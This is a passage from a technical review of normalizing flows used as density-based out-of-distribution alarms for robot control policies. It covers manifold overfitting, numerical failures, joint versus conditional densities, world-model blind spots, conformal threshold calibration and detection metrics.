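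Alternatively, the flow can model only the state, with a classifier trained to output a probability for each of the eight levels given the state. The score is then log p(s) + log P(a | s). This is better when the actions have no natural order, such as a choice between drugs, because dequantisation would place drugs with adjacent numbers next to each other even though the numbering is arbitrary.

Continuous actions can also pile up on single values. When a controller commands more torque than a motor can supply, the recorded action is exactly 1 or −1. Many flow policies end with a hyperbolic tangent to keep actions between these limits, and its inverse is infinite at the limits. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) therefore clips recorded actions to within one millionth of the limits, where the inverse is about ±7.25. It also replaces the usual Gaussian base with a uniform distribution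 between −1 and 1 passed through an inverse hyperbolic tangent. If the coupling layers did nothing, this inverse would cancel the final hyperbolic tangent, and the density would be ½ all the way to the limits. With a standard Gaussian base, the same untrained flow would give a log-density of about −14 nats at the clipped values, which the layers would have to learn to correct.

Clipping makes the log density finite, but the clipped actions share one value, and the flow can still learn a density spike there. Overrated actions tend to lie at the limits, so the spike could prevent an alarm from catching them. Small random shifts inward would spread out the clipped actions. A separate classifier could also predict whether each torque is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so that the flow models only the torques in between.

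### Data on a thin surface

Spikes can also form along a whole surface. If the recordings include both the sine and the cosine of an angle, their squares always add up to 1, so the pair always lies on a circle. If a deterministic controller chose the walker's actions, the state determines all six torques, so the 23 coordinates vary in at most 17 dimensions. Tumay and colleagues suspect that valid states in their medical data lie on a sharp surface of this kind.

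One Gaussian coordinate is enough to show the effect on the log density. Its average log density is −ln σ − ½ ln(2πe).

| Standard deviation σ | Average log density (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 3.19 |
| 0.001 | 5.49 |

Shrinking a density's spread in one dimension from 1 to 0.001 raises the log-likelihood of a typical point by 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Six torques determined exactly by the state would together contribute 41 nats at this spread and more at any smaller one, so a model of such data can always raise its likelihood by narrowing its density further.

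Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) show why this is harmful in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*. In their simplest example, 30 per cent of the data equal −1 and 70 per cent equal 1. The model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians centred on these values. With the wrong proportions, 80 and 20 per cent, its average log density is 0.58 nats lower than with the right ones. Making both Gaussians 1.8 times narrower makes up the difference, and narrowing them further gives the wrong model a higher average log density than the original right one. When they trained a variational autoencoder on these data, it gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

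Their theorem covers smooth surfaces in general. For any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it is the true distribution of the data, some sequence of densities approaches it while growing without limit at every point of the surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) illustrates this with data that have one peak along a curve. The likelihood grows without limit in two sequences of models, but one sequence ends up with two peaks and the other with three.

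An alarm based on the flow's density can go wrong in two ways. Along the surface where the data lie, the flow may give a rare limp a higher density than a normal stride. Off the surface, the alarm becomes oversensitive. If the spread is 0.001, a deviation of 0.01 in a single sensor is ten standard deviations and lowers the log-density by 50 nats.

The easiest remedy is to delete coordinates that are constant or can be computed from the others. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can remove linear redundancy. *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes numerically singular Jacobians when flows are trained to map a Gaussian onto a lower-dimensional surface. In its examples, training was unstable and overfitted on one-dimensional data, but converged well on data that filled two dimensions.

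When the data lie on a curved surface, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues first train an encoder that compresses the data to fewer coordinates and a decoder that restores them, and then fit the density to the compressed data. They prove that this recovers the true distribution, given enough data and capacity. A detector built this way also has to check how well the decoder restores each state-action pair, because the encoder may give a pair far from the surface compressed coordinates similar to those of recorded pairs.

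Adding a little noise to the training data limits the damage. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on a standardised coordinate, the data's thinness along that coordinate can raise a well-fitted model's log-likelihood by at most about 4.6 nats. But the density is still very peaked, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that noise followed by ordinary training was not enough in their experiments. *SoftFlow* (2020) varies the noise level and gives that level to the flow as an extra input, so that the flow learns the data distribution at a range of noise levels.

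### Exploding scales and failed inverses

In an affine coupling flow, thin data drive the log scales k upwards because each k adds to the log density. If k reaches 89, exp(k) exceeds the largest single-precision number, and the loss becomes infinite or undefined. A single unusual batch can also cause this overflow early in training.

A hyperbolic tangent bounds each log scale, which also limits how high the likelihood can go. If k stays between −1 and 1, and six alternating layers rescale each of the walker's 23 coordinates three times, the log determinant can't exceed 69 nats and the log density can't exceed about 48. The bound also makes the flow less flexible, because the scales can stretch a coordinate by a factor of at most e³, about 20. This is another reason to standardise the data first.

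Normalisation inside the networks also helps. Ghugare and Eysenbach found that layer normalisation, which brings the signals within a network layer to a common mean and spread, was enough to train deep flows without the special normalisation layers of earlier designs. Tarasov and Katzschmann use layer normalisation in a flow with 14 coupling layers.

Very small scales cause a less visible failure. Suppose a layer computes z = x · exp(k) + t with exp(k) = 10⁻⁸ and t = 1. For x = 3 the exact result is 1.00000003, which single precision rounds to 1. The inverse then returns 0 instead of 3. The flow is invertible in exact arithmetic, but in single precision different pairs share a latent point, and the change-of-variables formula no longer holds. This error can be measured by mapping validation pairs to latent space and back and comparing the results with the originals. The test should also include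 unfamiliar pairs, since the scales may be far more extreme away from the data.

### Dependent steps and rare events

The walker's simulator records 125 steps per second, so neighbouring state-action pairs are almost identical. Maximum likelihood treats them as independent. The average log density still estimates the right quantity, but with much less precision than the same number of independent pairs would give. The medical dataset has 17,865 samples from 379 patients, about 47 per patient. Tumay and colleagues cut these samples from longer records with a sliding window. Wang and colleagues train on overlapping sequences of actions, and two 16-step sequences that start one step apart share 15 actions.

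Randomly splitting recorded state-action pairs puts near-copies of the training pairs into the validation set, so a flow that has memorised individual trajectories will look as if it generalises. Each trajectory, or all the data from each patient, should stay on one side of the split. Uncertainty should likewise be estimated by resampling trajectories instead of steps.

Rare events are a problem even in a large dataset. If stumbles make up 0.1 per cent of the recordings, a batch of 256 pairs contains one about a quarter of the time. The density the flow assigns to stumbles therefore depends mostly on how its networks extrapolate and on the tails of the base distribution. At a latent value of 10, the log density of a standard Gaussian is about −51 nats, while that of a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, is about −8. An affine flow with bounded scales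 and shifts can't turn Gaussian tails into heavy ones, so a heavy-tailed base may fit outliers better. Checking whether the resulting densities are right requires more recordings of stumbles.

### Overfitting and the choice of model

An overfitted flow concentrates density around the training pairs and assigns low density to new pairs from the same gait. During training, the training likelihood keeps rising while the validation likelihood levels off and then falls. Practitioners usually keep the weights with the best validation likelihood, compare designs by the same measure, and compute the final reported likelihood on a third set of trajectories. Likelihoods are comparable only between flows that use the same coordinates and the same added noise.

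The flow with the best likelihood may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Cook and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.1 per cent after one epoch and 84.4 per cent after about 1,000. The decline began long before the validation loss rose, because the flow was also assigning higher density to the unfamiliar images. They settled on one epoch for all their flows. Architecture had little consistent effect. Glow scored almost 5 percentage points higher than RealNVP on house numbers but slightly lower on a harder set of photographs. These flows worked with hundreds of image features, and a walker's 23 coordinates may behave differently. Saving the weights after every epoch and testing several versions on deliberately altered recordings is still worthwhile.

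Likelihood can also be a poor predictor of a policy's return. Durkan and colleagues reported that splines clearly improved held-out likelihoods, but Tarasov and Katzschmann saw no improvement in return when they replaced affine layers with splines, even after substantial tuning.

### Separate behaviours and a base with one peak

In the earlier example, half the recorded actions in a state lie near 0 and the other half near 1. A continuous, increasing map sends the first group to negative latent values and the second to positive ones. The gap between the groups maps to latent values around 0, where a Gaussian base density peaks, so the density in the gap is about 0.4 times the slope of the map. A log density of −20 nats there requires a slope of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is small enough to cause the rounding failure described above. Bounds on the log scales make such slopes even harder to reach.

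In practice, flows leave a bridge of false density between separate groups of data. In higher dimensions the bridge can become very thin, but the flow still scores a state-action pair on it as familiar. Such a pair could blend two gaits and make the walker fall. Adding layers helps only to a limited extent, because a flow with a single Gaussian base would need unlimited stretching or shrinking to fit truly separate groups perfectly.

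Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, change the base instead. They draw a point z from a Gaussian and accept it with a probability a(z) that a small network learns. If the first T − 1 draws all fail, they accept the next one regardless. The resulting base density is

p₀(z) = (1 − α) · a(z)π(z)/Z + α · π(z), with α = (1 − Z)^(T−1),

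where π is the Gaussian density and Z is the average acceptance probability. Where a(z) is zero, the base has a hole, and the flow can map the gap between two behaviours onto it. The hole isn't quite empty. With Z = 0.5 and T = 10, its density is still 0.2 per cent of the Gaussian's, a drop of 6.2 nats.

Feng and colleagues learn a separate acceptance function for each class of object in their data. Their training objective, based on the information bottleneck, adds a little noise to the inputs and includes a term that favours latent points that are informative about their class. They tested whether the method could use an object detector's outputs to recognise objects outside the detector's training classes. The table gives AUROC on two image collections and, for the first, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

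| Base distribution | Pascal VOC, AUROC | Pascal VOC, true positives | MS COCO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 0.915 | 72.2% | 0.924 |
| Learned acceptance, no classes | 0.924 | 72.8% | 0.925 |
| Learned acceptance by class | 0.919 | 72.5% | 0.924 |
| Gaussian mixture, bottleneck training | 0.934 | 73.1% | 0.924 |
| Learned acceptance by class, bottleneck training | 0.946 | 78.5% | 0.934 |

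The full method performs best, but a more flexible base contributes little without the new training objective. On synthetic data, the benefit also depends on the coupling layers. For a ring of Gaussian clusters, replacing a Gaussian mixture with learned acceptance under the same objective lowered the KL divergence from 2.34 to 1.67 with affine layers, but only from 1.77 to 1.65 with spline layers, so the more flexible spline map had already removed much of the problem.

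Feng and colleagues also ran the method on a flying inspection robot, where it added little computing time and beat the alternatives at low false-positive rates. None of these tests used state-action pairs. Recordings of a walker have no object classes, although a label for the gait or the controller might work instead. Estimating Z also delays start-up.

Later flows for control have mostly kept a connected base distribution and relied on the map to shape the density. Wang and colleagues and Tumay and colleagues use a standard Gaussian base, and Tarasov and Katzschmann use a uniform one. Such flows can still make strong policies. Tarasov and Katzschmann's agent averaged 74.8 points over ten groups of simulated robot tasks, against 52.3 for the next-best method. But it draws 32 candidate actions, adjusts them, and executes the one with the highest estimated value, so a stray sample from a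 bridge may do no harm. A density alarm has no such second check, and how much bridges weaken it on real state-action data is an open question. In principle, the continuous flow that matched the four clusters of Chae and colleagues can also form bridges.

### A recipe with six coupling layers

Tumay and colleagues give complete settings for a RealNVP flow, the affine coupling design of Dinh and colleagues:

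| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 6 affine coupling layers |
| Networks | 2 hidden layers of 256 units, ReLU activation |
| Log scales | Bounded with a hyperbolic tangent |
| Base | Standard Gaussian |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001, no weight decay |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Halve after 7 epochs without improvement |
| Stopping | After 15 epochs without improvement, or 100 in total |

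For the walker, these settings give about 450,000 weights if one network per layer supplies both scales and shifts, which is few enough for an ordinary graphics card. The input combines the action with the next state instead of the present one, but still has 23 coordinates. Tumay and colleagues used the same settings for a one-legged hopping robot (14 coordinates), Half Cheetah (23) and the medical data (73). They first discarded 22 to 27.5 per cent of the samples in the robot datasets.

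The coupling flow averaged a log density on test data of 21.3 nats for the walker, 6.6 for Half Cheetah and −61.9 for the medical data. These were all higher than the continuous flow's averages of 18.0, −32.9 and −80.4. On the hopper, the coupling flow's average was lower, at −258 nats compared with 8.0 for the continuous flow.

The poor hopper average could come from a flow that is wrong everywhere or from one that is wrong on only a few pairs. If 99 per cent of the pairs had a log density of 8, the remaining 1 per cent would need to average about −26,600 to produce this figure, and an affine flow can give such values to outliers. The median and the lowest percentiles would show which explanation is right. A few extreme pairs are the likelier cause, because the same coupling flow was the best of five density models at detecting altered hopper data.

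## Choosing between joint, conditional and next-state densities

Tumay and colleagues fit their flow to the action together with the next state. Other work on control fits flows to the current state and action, or only to the action in a given state. All of these flows use the same change-of-variables formula, but a low density means something different for each. The table compares five options for the walker. Here s′ is the next state, p(a | s) is the behaviour density, and p(s′ | s, a) is the transition density.

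| Density | Coordinates transformed | A low value indicates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State density p(s) | 17 | a rare state | the action |
| Behaviour density | 6 | an action unusual for this state | how common the state is |
| Joint density p(s, a) | 23 | a rare state-action pair | whether the state or the action is the rare part |
| Next-state form p(s′, a) | 23 | a rare combination of action and outcome | the state before the action |
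| Transition density | 17 | an unexpected outcome | how common the state-action pair is |

The densities also differ in when an alarm can use them. An alarm on p(s) can run before the policy chooses an action. The behaviour and joint densities require the action but not its outcome. The next-state and transition densities require s′, so the system must either predict it or act and then measure it.

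### How the state and the action trade off

The product rule gives log p(s, a) = log p(s) + log p(a | s). Suppose the walker's alarm goes off when the joint log density falls below −32.

| Situation | State | Action given state | Joint | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, ordinary action | −14 | −5 | −19 | no |
| Common state, strange action | −14 | −15 | −29 | no |
| Rare state, ordinary action | −28 | −5 | −33 | yes |

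The strange action, which might be a full reverse torque at the knee in mid-stride, has about 1/22,000 of the density of the ordinary one, but it passes because the state is so common. The rare state triggers the alarm, though it might be a harmless walk slightly faster than usual. Raising the threshold to −28 would catch the strange action but would also flag ordinary actions in every state that scores below −23.

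This masking is worse because the state has more coordinates than the action. If all the coordinates were independent Gaussians, log p(s) would have a standard deviation of 2.9 nats, compared with only 1.7 for log p(a | s).

An alarm can instead test the two parts separately, for example by flagging a state with log density below −26 or an action with conditional log density below −12. This catches both the strange action and the rare state, and shows the operator which one is the problem. A strange action in a familiar state can be replaced with a more usual one. In an unfamiliar state, a different action may not help, so slowing down or handing over control is more sensible. However, separate tests miss pairs that are moderately unusual in both respects. A state at −25 with an action at −11 passes both tests, although the joint log density is −36. Adding a test of the joint density covers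 this case but causes more false alarms.

Two flows, one for the state density p(s) and one for the conditional action density p(a|s), also give the joint density, because their log densities add up to log p(s, a). *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the same split with diffusion models, training one on states and another on actions given the state. A single coupling flow over all 23 coordinates (17 for the state and 6 for the action) generally doesn't give p(s) and p(a|s) separately, since finding p(s) would mean integrating over every action. An autoregressive flow gives both if it puts the state before the action in every layer, because the terms for the state coordinates then sum to log p(s).

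*Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead models the joint distribution of states and actions, to address shift in the whole distribution rather than treat the two separately. This is reasonable for training a policy, where a single constraint is convenient, but separate state and action scores are more informative for an alarm.

A fixed threshold on the behaviour density also has a flaw, because actions vary more in some states than in others. Suppose that in one state the six recorded torques vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most typical action there has a log density of −1.4. In another state the standard deviation is 0.05, and an action that is two standard deviations off in every torque has a higher log density, 0.5, even though an action at least that unusual occurs there only about once in 2,000 steps.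 One remedy is to draw 1,000 actions, for example, from the flow in the current state and count how many have a lower log density than the proposed action.

### Actions in states the flow has never seen

A conditional flow computes its scales and shifts from whatever state it receives. The formula that Papamakarios and colleagues give for the density of a flow policy's actions has no term for how often that state occurred in training.

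The density must also integrate to 1 over the actions in every state. The walker's six torques each range from −1 to 1, so the action space has a volume of 2⁶ = 64. If the flow keeps its actions within these limits, its average density is 1/64, so even when the walker is lying on its back, at least one action has a log density of −4.2 or more, which is higher than the −5 of the ordinary action in the example. A program that searches for an action with a high behaviour density will therefore find one in any state.

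The network's extrapolation determines which actions get this density. Suppose that the torso never tilts by more than 0.2 radians in the recordings, and that the average hip torque is −2 times the tilt. At a tilt of 0.8 radians, the network might continue the line to −1.6, which is more than the motor can supply, or level off at −0.4, since both fit the recordings equally well.

Familiar states also require some generalisation. *CoDrift* (2026), an offline learning method, starts from the observation that continuous-control data almost never contain exactly the same state twice, so there is usually only one recorded action from the behaviour density at each state. The flow has to infer the rest of the density from similar states, which works if the data contain many of them but is guesswork if they contain none.

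*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) defines OOD actions as those outside the behaviour policy's support at a state in the dataset, and treats OOD states as a separate problem. The behaviour density p(a|s) can thus constrain a policy at recorded states, but an alarm for unfamiliar states also needs p(s). A flow for p(s) extrapolates too, but its total probability is shared across all states, so density misplaced on unfamiliar states leaves less for the recorded ones, which weakly discourages such misplacement during training. A conditional flow is normalised separately at each state, so density misplaced among the actions of a state that never occurs in training does not reduce the density available at recorded states.

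### Next states and outcomes

Tumay and colleagues wanted to measure coverage, or how well the dataset represents the situations that a dynamics model generates while a policy trains on it. They rejected the transition density because it describes the outcomes of a state-action pair, not how often the pair occurs. A pair recorded only once may have a perfectly predictable outcome. They also considered p(s′, a | s), which they say could provide more context-specific information, but they preferred to assess coverage without conditioning on the present state. A stronger reason to reject it is that, like the behaviour density, it would integrate to 1 in every state, whether or not the dataset covers that state.

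The next-state form has a practical advantage here because p(s′, a) is low as soon as the dynamics model predicts an absurd next state, whereas p(s, a) does not include that state until the following step.

Tumay and colleagues concede that their density can't distinguish between previous states that share the same action and next state, so they call it a proxy for coverage and not a direct measure of the dynamics model's accuracy. For example, clinicians lower the heart pump's level mostly for stable patients, so a low level followed by stable blood pressure is common. Suppose the policy lowers the level for an unstable patient and the model wrongly predicts stable blood pressure. Then p(s′, a) would be high, but p(s, a) would be low because clinicians rarely make that decision. For the walker, s′ comes only 0.008 seconds after s, so the two densities should mostly agree except when a foot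 strikes the ground.

The transition density helps detect a different kind of fault, such as a worn motor or a slippery floor, where the walker may take a familiar action in a familiar state and end up somewhere unexpected. But it can't replace the joint density, and a low value may only mean that an outcome that normally varies was unusual this time.

A flow can also model the joint density of the state, action, next state and reward. Cho, How and Sun (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL*, fit an autoregressive flow to all four and remove the connections between variables that do not affect each other according to a causal graph given in advance. They use the flow both as a dynamics model and to detect its own erroneous predictions, because they want the policy to explore beyond the data without a general penalty. For the walker, this flow would have 41 coordinates, and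 the joint log density would be a sum of four terms, so a high term could hide a low one. In a deterministic simulator, the state and action determine the next state and reward, so the data would lie on a surface of at most 23 dimensions, which would cause spikes in the density.

### Images and learned representations

When the state is a camera image, a joint density over raw pixels and torques is unlikely to reveal a strange action. If the pixels were 12,288 independent Gaussian coordinates, the log density would vary between images with a standard deviation of 78 nats, so a 10-nat drop caused by the action would be too small to notice. Real pixels are not independent, so the 78-nat figure is only a rough guide.

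The usual alternative is to compress each image with an encoder into a much shorter vector, called a code. A world model is a dynamics model that typically predicts the next code from the current code and action. A flow over a code of 32 numbers and six torques is easy to train, but it must be refitted whenever the encoder changes, because even doubling all 32 numbers would lower every log density by 22 nats. A more serious problem is that an encoder can give a strange image the same code as a familiar one, and a density model that receives only the codes then can't distinguish the two images.

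Predicted codes can also look familiar when the prediction is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but the training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted the result of steering into that area, the predicted car teleported to a safe place. A detector that scores only the predicted code would not flag this prediction as unusual. Seo and colleagues therefore score the current code and the action together, though they use ensemble disagreement instead of a flow.

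*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) traces a related failure to the training data. Its simulated car also learned from collision-free drives. The recordings contained many positions near the obstacle, but only the few steering commands that were safe there. As a result, the world model learned to respond too weakly to steering near the obstacle. For an unsafe command, it predicted a code close to the recorded ones, so a flow-matching score did not flag it.

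Yu and colleagues prove that a detector can miss large prediction errors under fairly simple conditions. Suppose that changing the steering by one unit moves the true next code by at least 1 and the predicted code by at most 0.1. Suppose also that the detector's score rises by at most 1 per unit of movement in the predicted code, and that a recorded command scores 0.05 below the alarm threshold. Changing that command by 0.5 moves the true code by at least 0.5 and the predicted code by at most 0.05. If the prediction for the recorded command was accurate, the error is now at least 0.45, but the score has risen by at most 0.05, so the alarm still doesn't go off. Including the action in the score makes this less likely, but Yu and colleagues extend their analysis to such scores too.

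Yu and colleagues penalise world models during training if their predictions barely change with the action, but only where data are plentiful. They then used each detector to filter the commands of a random controller in 200 simulated drives. With the flow-matching score, the penalty reduced the number of unsafe drives from 18 to 8. It also raised the share of safe drives from 60 to 80 per cent with nearest-neighbour distances and from 38 to 44 per cent with ensemble disagreement, which suggests that the world model was a common cause of the failures. The penalty doesn't help with unfamiliar images, which Yu and colleagues leave as a separate problem.

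An invertible encoder discards no information. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow as the encoder and trains it jointly with a network that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next code. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density for the next image, given the earlier images and actions. Training adds noise to the images, so this is the density of noisy images. Different images can't share a code, so the encoder can't make prediction trivial by giving every image the same one.

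In Flappy Bird, this model planned well enough to pass 100 pipes in all ten test games. A version with an invertible encoder but a different training objective never passed more than one, so invertibility alone does not explain the result. The model also has drawbacks as an alarm, because its code is as large as the image and its exact density is a transition density, which may not be low even for a rare state-action pair. Invertibility also doesn't determine which differences between images most affect the distances between their codes. For tasks that rely on such distances, Li and colleagues train an extra network to recover the action from two successive codes. Yu and colleagues tested the same idea on their own world model and found that it did not eliminate the missed alarms.

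### Density ratios in imitation learning

Imitation learning offers some evidence on what a joint density adds. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, compare the expert's joint density p_e with that of the learning agent, p_π. The agent can practise in a simulator and receives the reward

log p_e(s, a) − log p_π(s, a).

The reward can be the log ratio of the expert's joint state-action density to the agent's. Maximising its average minimises the KL divergence from the agent's density to the expert's. By the product rule, this reward is the log ratio of the state densities plus the log ratio of the action densities given the state. Copying the expert's actions addresses only the action term, while the state term penalises drifting into states that the expert seldom visits. Changes of units cancel because they shift both log densities equally.

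Training one flow on the expert's data and another independently on the agent's worked badly. Freund and colleagues attribute this partly to each flow having to score data unlike its own training data, which a flow used as an alarm must also do. They therefore trained the flows together. For any function x(s, a), the average of x over the agent's pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(x) over the expert's pairs, is at most the KL divergence, with equality when x is log p_π − log p_e, up to a constant. Freund and colleagues define x as the difference between the two flows' log densities and maximise this lower bound, so both flows learn from both sets of data.

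They tested the variants on five simulated robots with a single expert trajectory each. A score of 1 matches the expert.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two flows trained together | 1.01 |
| Ordinary network, same objective | 0.20 |
| Two flows trained independently | 0.16 |
| Expert's flow alone | about 0 |

Even when the flows were trained together, the score fell to −0.09 without a hyperbolic tangent to bound x. The failure of the expert's flow alone doesn't rule out a density alarm, since one trajectory is very little data and a reward has to rank all the agent's behaviour, while an alarm only has to flag the worst of it. The successful pair can't simply be reused for an alarm, because the objective depends only on the difference between the two log densities. An error common to both goes uncorrected unless training also includes a likelihood term for each flow.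 The method also needs data the agent collects as it learns, which offline learning rules out.

Some imitation methods leave the actions out. *IL-flOw* (2022) uses a conditional flow to model the expert's next state given the current state, p(s′ | s). Freund and colleagues also reached expert level on all their robots with flows that modelled only p(s), probably because a wrong torque soon affects the robot's posture and velocities. This short delay does little harm when an agent is practising in a simulator, but an alarm based on p(s) would detect a bad action only after the robot had taken it.

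## Setting an alarm threshold and measuring detection

An alarm needs a cut-off on the log density. Detection papers usually work with an anomaly score, here the negative log density, so that higher values mean more unusual data. Familiar data are enough to choose the cut-off, but measuring how well the alarm detects trouble requires examples of trouble, which are much harder to get.

### A percentile threshold

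The simplest recipe has four steps:

1. Set aside familiar trajectories that played no part in training the flow or in deciding when to stop.
2. Compute the log density of every state-action pair in them.
3. Decide what share of familiar pairs the alarm may flag, such as 1 per cent, and find that percentile.
4. In operation, flag every pair whose log density falls below it.

The threshold is the 1,000th lowest of the 100,000 log densities from 100 held-out walker episodes of 1,000 steps each. If the flow is even slightly overfitted, a threshold set on training pairs would be too high, and the alarm would go off too often.

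With a false-alarm rate of one per cent per step, the walker's alarm flags an average of ten steps in a 1,000-step episode of ordinary walking. The alarm runs 125 times a second, so this is more than one false alarm per second. If the steps were independent, only one episode in 23,000 would have no false alarms. Real steps are not independent, so false alarms come in bursts. If a typical burst lasts 20 steps, ten flagged steps per episode amount to one burst every two episodes, which is still too many for an alarm that stops the robot.

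Lowering the percentile reduces false alarms, but very low percentiles are hard to estimate from the held-out data. If steps were independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm in an episode at 5 per cent would require a per-step false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000. Only about five of the 100,000 held-out pairs would fall below the corresponding threshold, and all five may come from the same stumble.

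### Conformal calibration

Calibrating on whole episodes is easier. Each held-out episode gets a single score, the highest anomaly score at any of its steps. An alarm goes off during an episode exactly when this score exceeds the threshold, so calibration doesn't need to account for the number of steps or the dependence between them.

Conformal calibration turns the ranks of these scores into a guarantee. Suppose there are n calibration episodes and that the next familiar episode is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. For a false-alarm rate of at most α per episode, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

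k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration episodes and α = 5 per cent, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. A new familiar episode exceeds the 95th smallest score only if it ranks 96th to 100th among the hundred, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

The guarantee at 5 per cent requires at least 19 calibration episodes, and with 19 the threshold is the largest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 episodes for each task. With 18 episodes, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so no finite threshold has the guarantee.

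The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a threshold computed from a small set can have a true rate well above it. With 19 episodes, the true rate has about a 14 per cent chance of exceeding 10 per cent. With 99 episodes, the chance is about 2.5 per cent.

A false-alarm rate of five per cent per episode is also high for a robot that works all day. With eight-second episodes, it produces about 22 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm every ten hours, α must be 1/4,500, and the formula then requires at least 4,499 calibration episodes, which is ten hours of familiar walking.

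Seo and colleagues score each trajectory by a high percentile of its step scores instead of the maximum, and then apply the same rank formula across trajectories. With the 99th percentile, this guarantees that at least 95 per cent of familiar trajectories have no more than 1 per cent of their steps flagged. The threshold is also less sensitive to a single noisy score. But a walker could still trigger ten flags in an episode that meets the 1 per cent limit, so the method does not suit an alarm that stops the robot at the first flag.

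Both versions bound false alarms only on familiar data, and neither bounds the number of missed dangers. For example, suppose a detector ignores the robot and gives every episode a random score. If it is calibrated on 99 episodes, it still meets the 5 per cent guarantee on false alarms, but it detects only 5 per cent of disasters.

Seo and colleagues argue that a score above the threshold reliably indicates unfamiliar input, because such scores are rare on familiar data. The alarm's reliability also depends on how often unfamiliar input occurs. If one episode in 1,000 contains a fault and the alarm catches every fault, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

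In offline reinforcement learning, exchangeability usually fails from the start, because the recorded trajectories come from the behaviour policy, while the alarm monitors a new policy trained to perform better. Even a harmless improvement in gait changes the distribution of scores. The calibration episodes should therefore come from the new policy, which must first be run under supervision.

### Faults that last

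A threshold applied to single steps doesn't account for how long an anomaly has lasted. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a long run of similar errors instead of random ones. Earlier benchmarks mostly added independent noise at each step or changed a constant such as gravity. When Nasvytis and colleagues made the noise at each step depend on its past values, the leading detectors of the time failed to detect it.

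The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an old statistical remedy. It keeps a running total

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − κ),

where eₜ is the anomaly score, ν its average on familiar data and κ a small allowance. Suppose a worn sensor raises the walker's anomaly score by 3 nats at every step. A single-step threshold 10 nats above the average would rarely react. With κ = 1, the total grows by about 2 per step and reaches 40 after 20 steps, or 0.16 seconds. The alarm level for the total can come from the same conformal procedure, using the highest total in each calibration episode.

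Nasvytis and colleagues found that accumulating scores greatly reduced the number of steps before detection. They computed the scores from features of the time series, such as its autocorrelation. Accumulation doesn't help if the score doesn't respond to the fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight methods, including a basic CUSUM detector whose average AUROC over nine kinds of fault was 0.495, no better than guessing.

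A flow can also model a whole sequence of robot data at once, but then an unfinished episode looks unusual merely because it is unfinished. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) reports this problem with MVT-Flow, a flow for robot time series, and addresses it by cutting training episodes off at random points so that the flow also trains on incomplete ones.

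### Measuring detection

Papers on detection use several measures, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of anomalies that the alarm flags |
| False-positive rate | Share of familiar cases that it flags |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true-positive rate and the share of familiar cases left alone |
| AUROC | Chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random familiar case |
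| AUPRC | Average share of alarms that are correct, across all thresholds |
| False-positive rate at 95% | False-positive rate when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the first alarm |

AUROC is the most common detection metric because it needs no threshold, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody could use. Suppose the anomaly scores of familiar and unfamiliar steps are Gaussian with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, the alarm flags only half of the unfamiliar steps. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 steps, it flags about 6 per cent.

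The timing of a fault can also distort measured detection. Mittag and colleagues always introduced the fault a third of the way through the episode, so any score that rises with time would appear to detect it. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a matching clean episode. One detector, based on how fast nearby trajectories move apart, had a high AUROC before this correction and 0.539 after it. Average detection delay also depends on how the test counts missed faults. Mittag and colleagues record an undetected fault as if the alarm had gone off at the final step.

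### Five density estimators on shifted data

Tumay and colleagues compared a coupling flow with four other density models: a kernel density estimate, a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model and a continuous flow. All five take the same next-state inputs, which have 14 coordinates for the hopper, 23 for Half Cheetah and the walker, and 73 for the medical data.

They made the unfamiliar data by picking five trajectories at random for each test set and adding Gaussian noise with mean μ and a small spread to every observation and action. They then mixed these noisy copies with the originals. A larger μ moves the copies further from the originals and makes them easier to detect. The test sets had 7,992 samples for the hopper, 10,000 for Half Cheetah, 9,546 for the walker and 400 for the medical data. Every model used the first percentile of its validation scores as its threshold.

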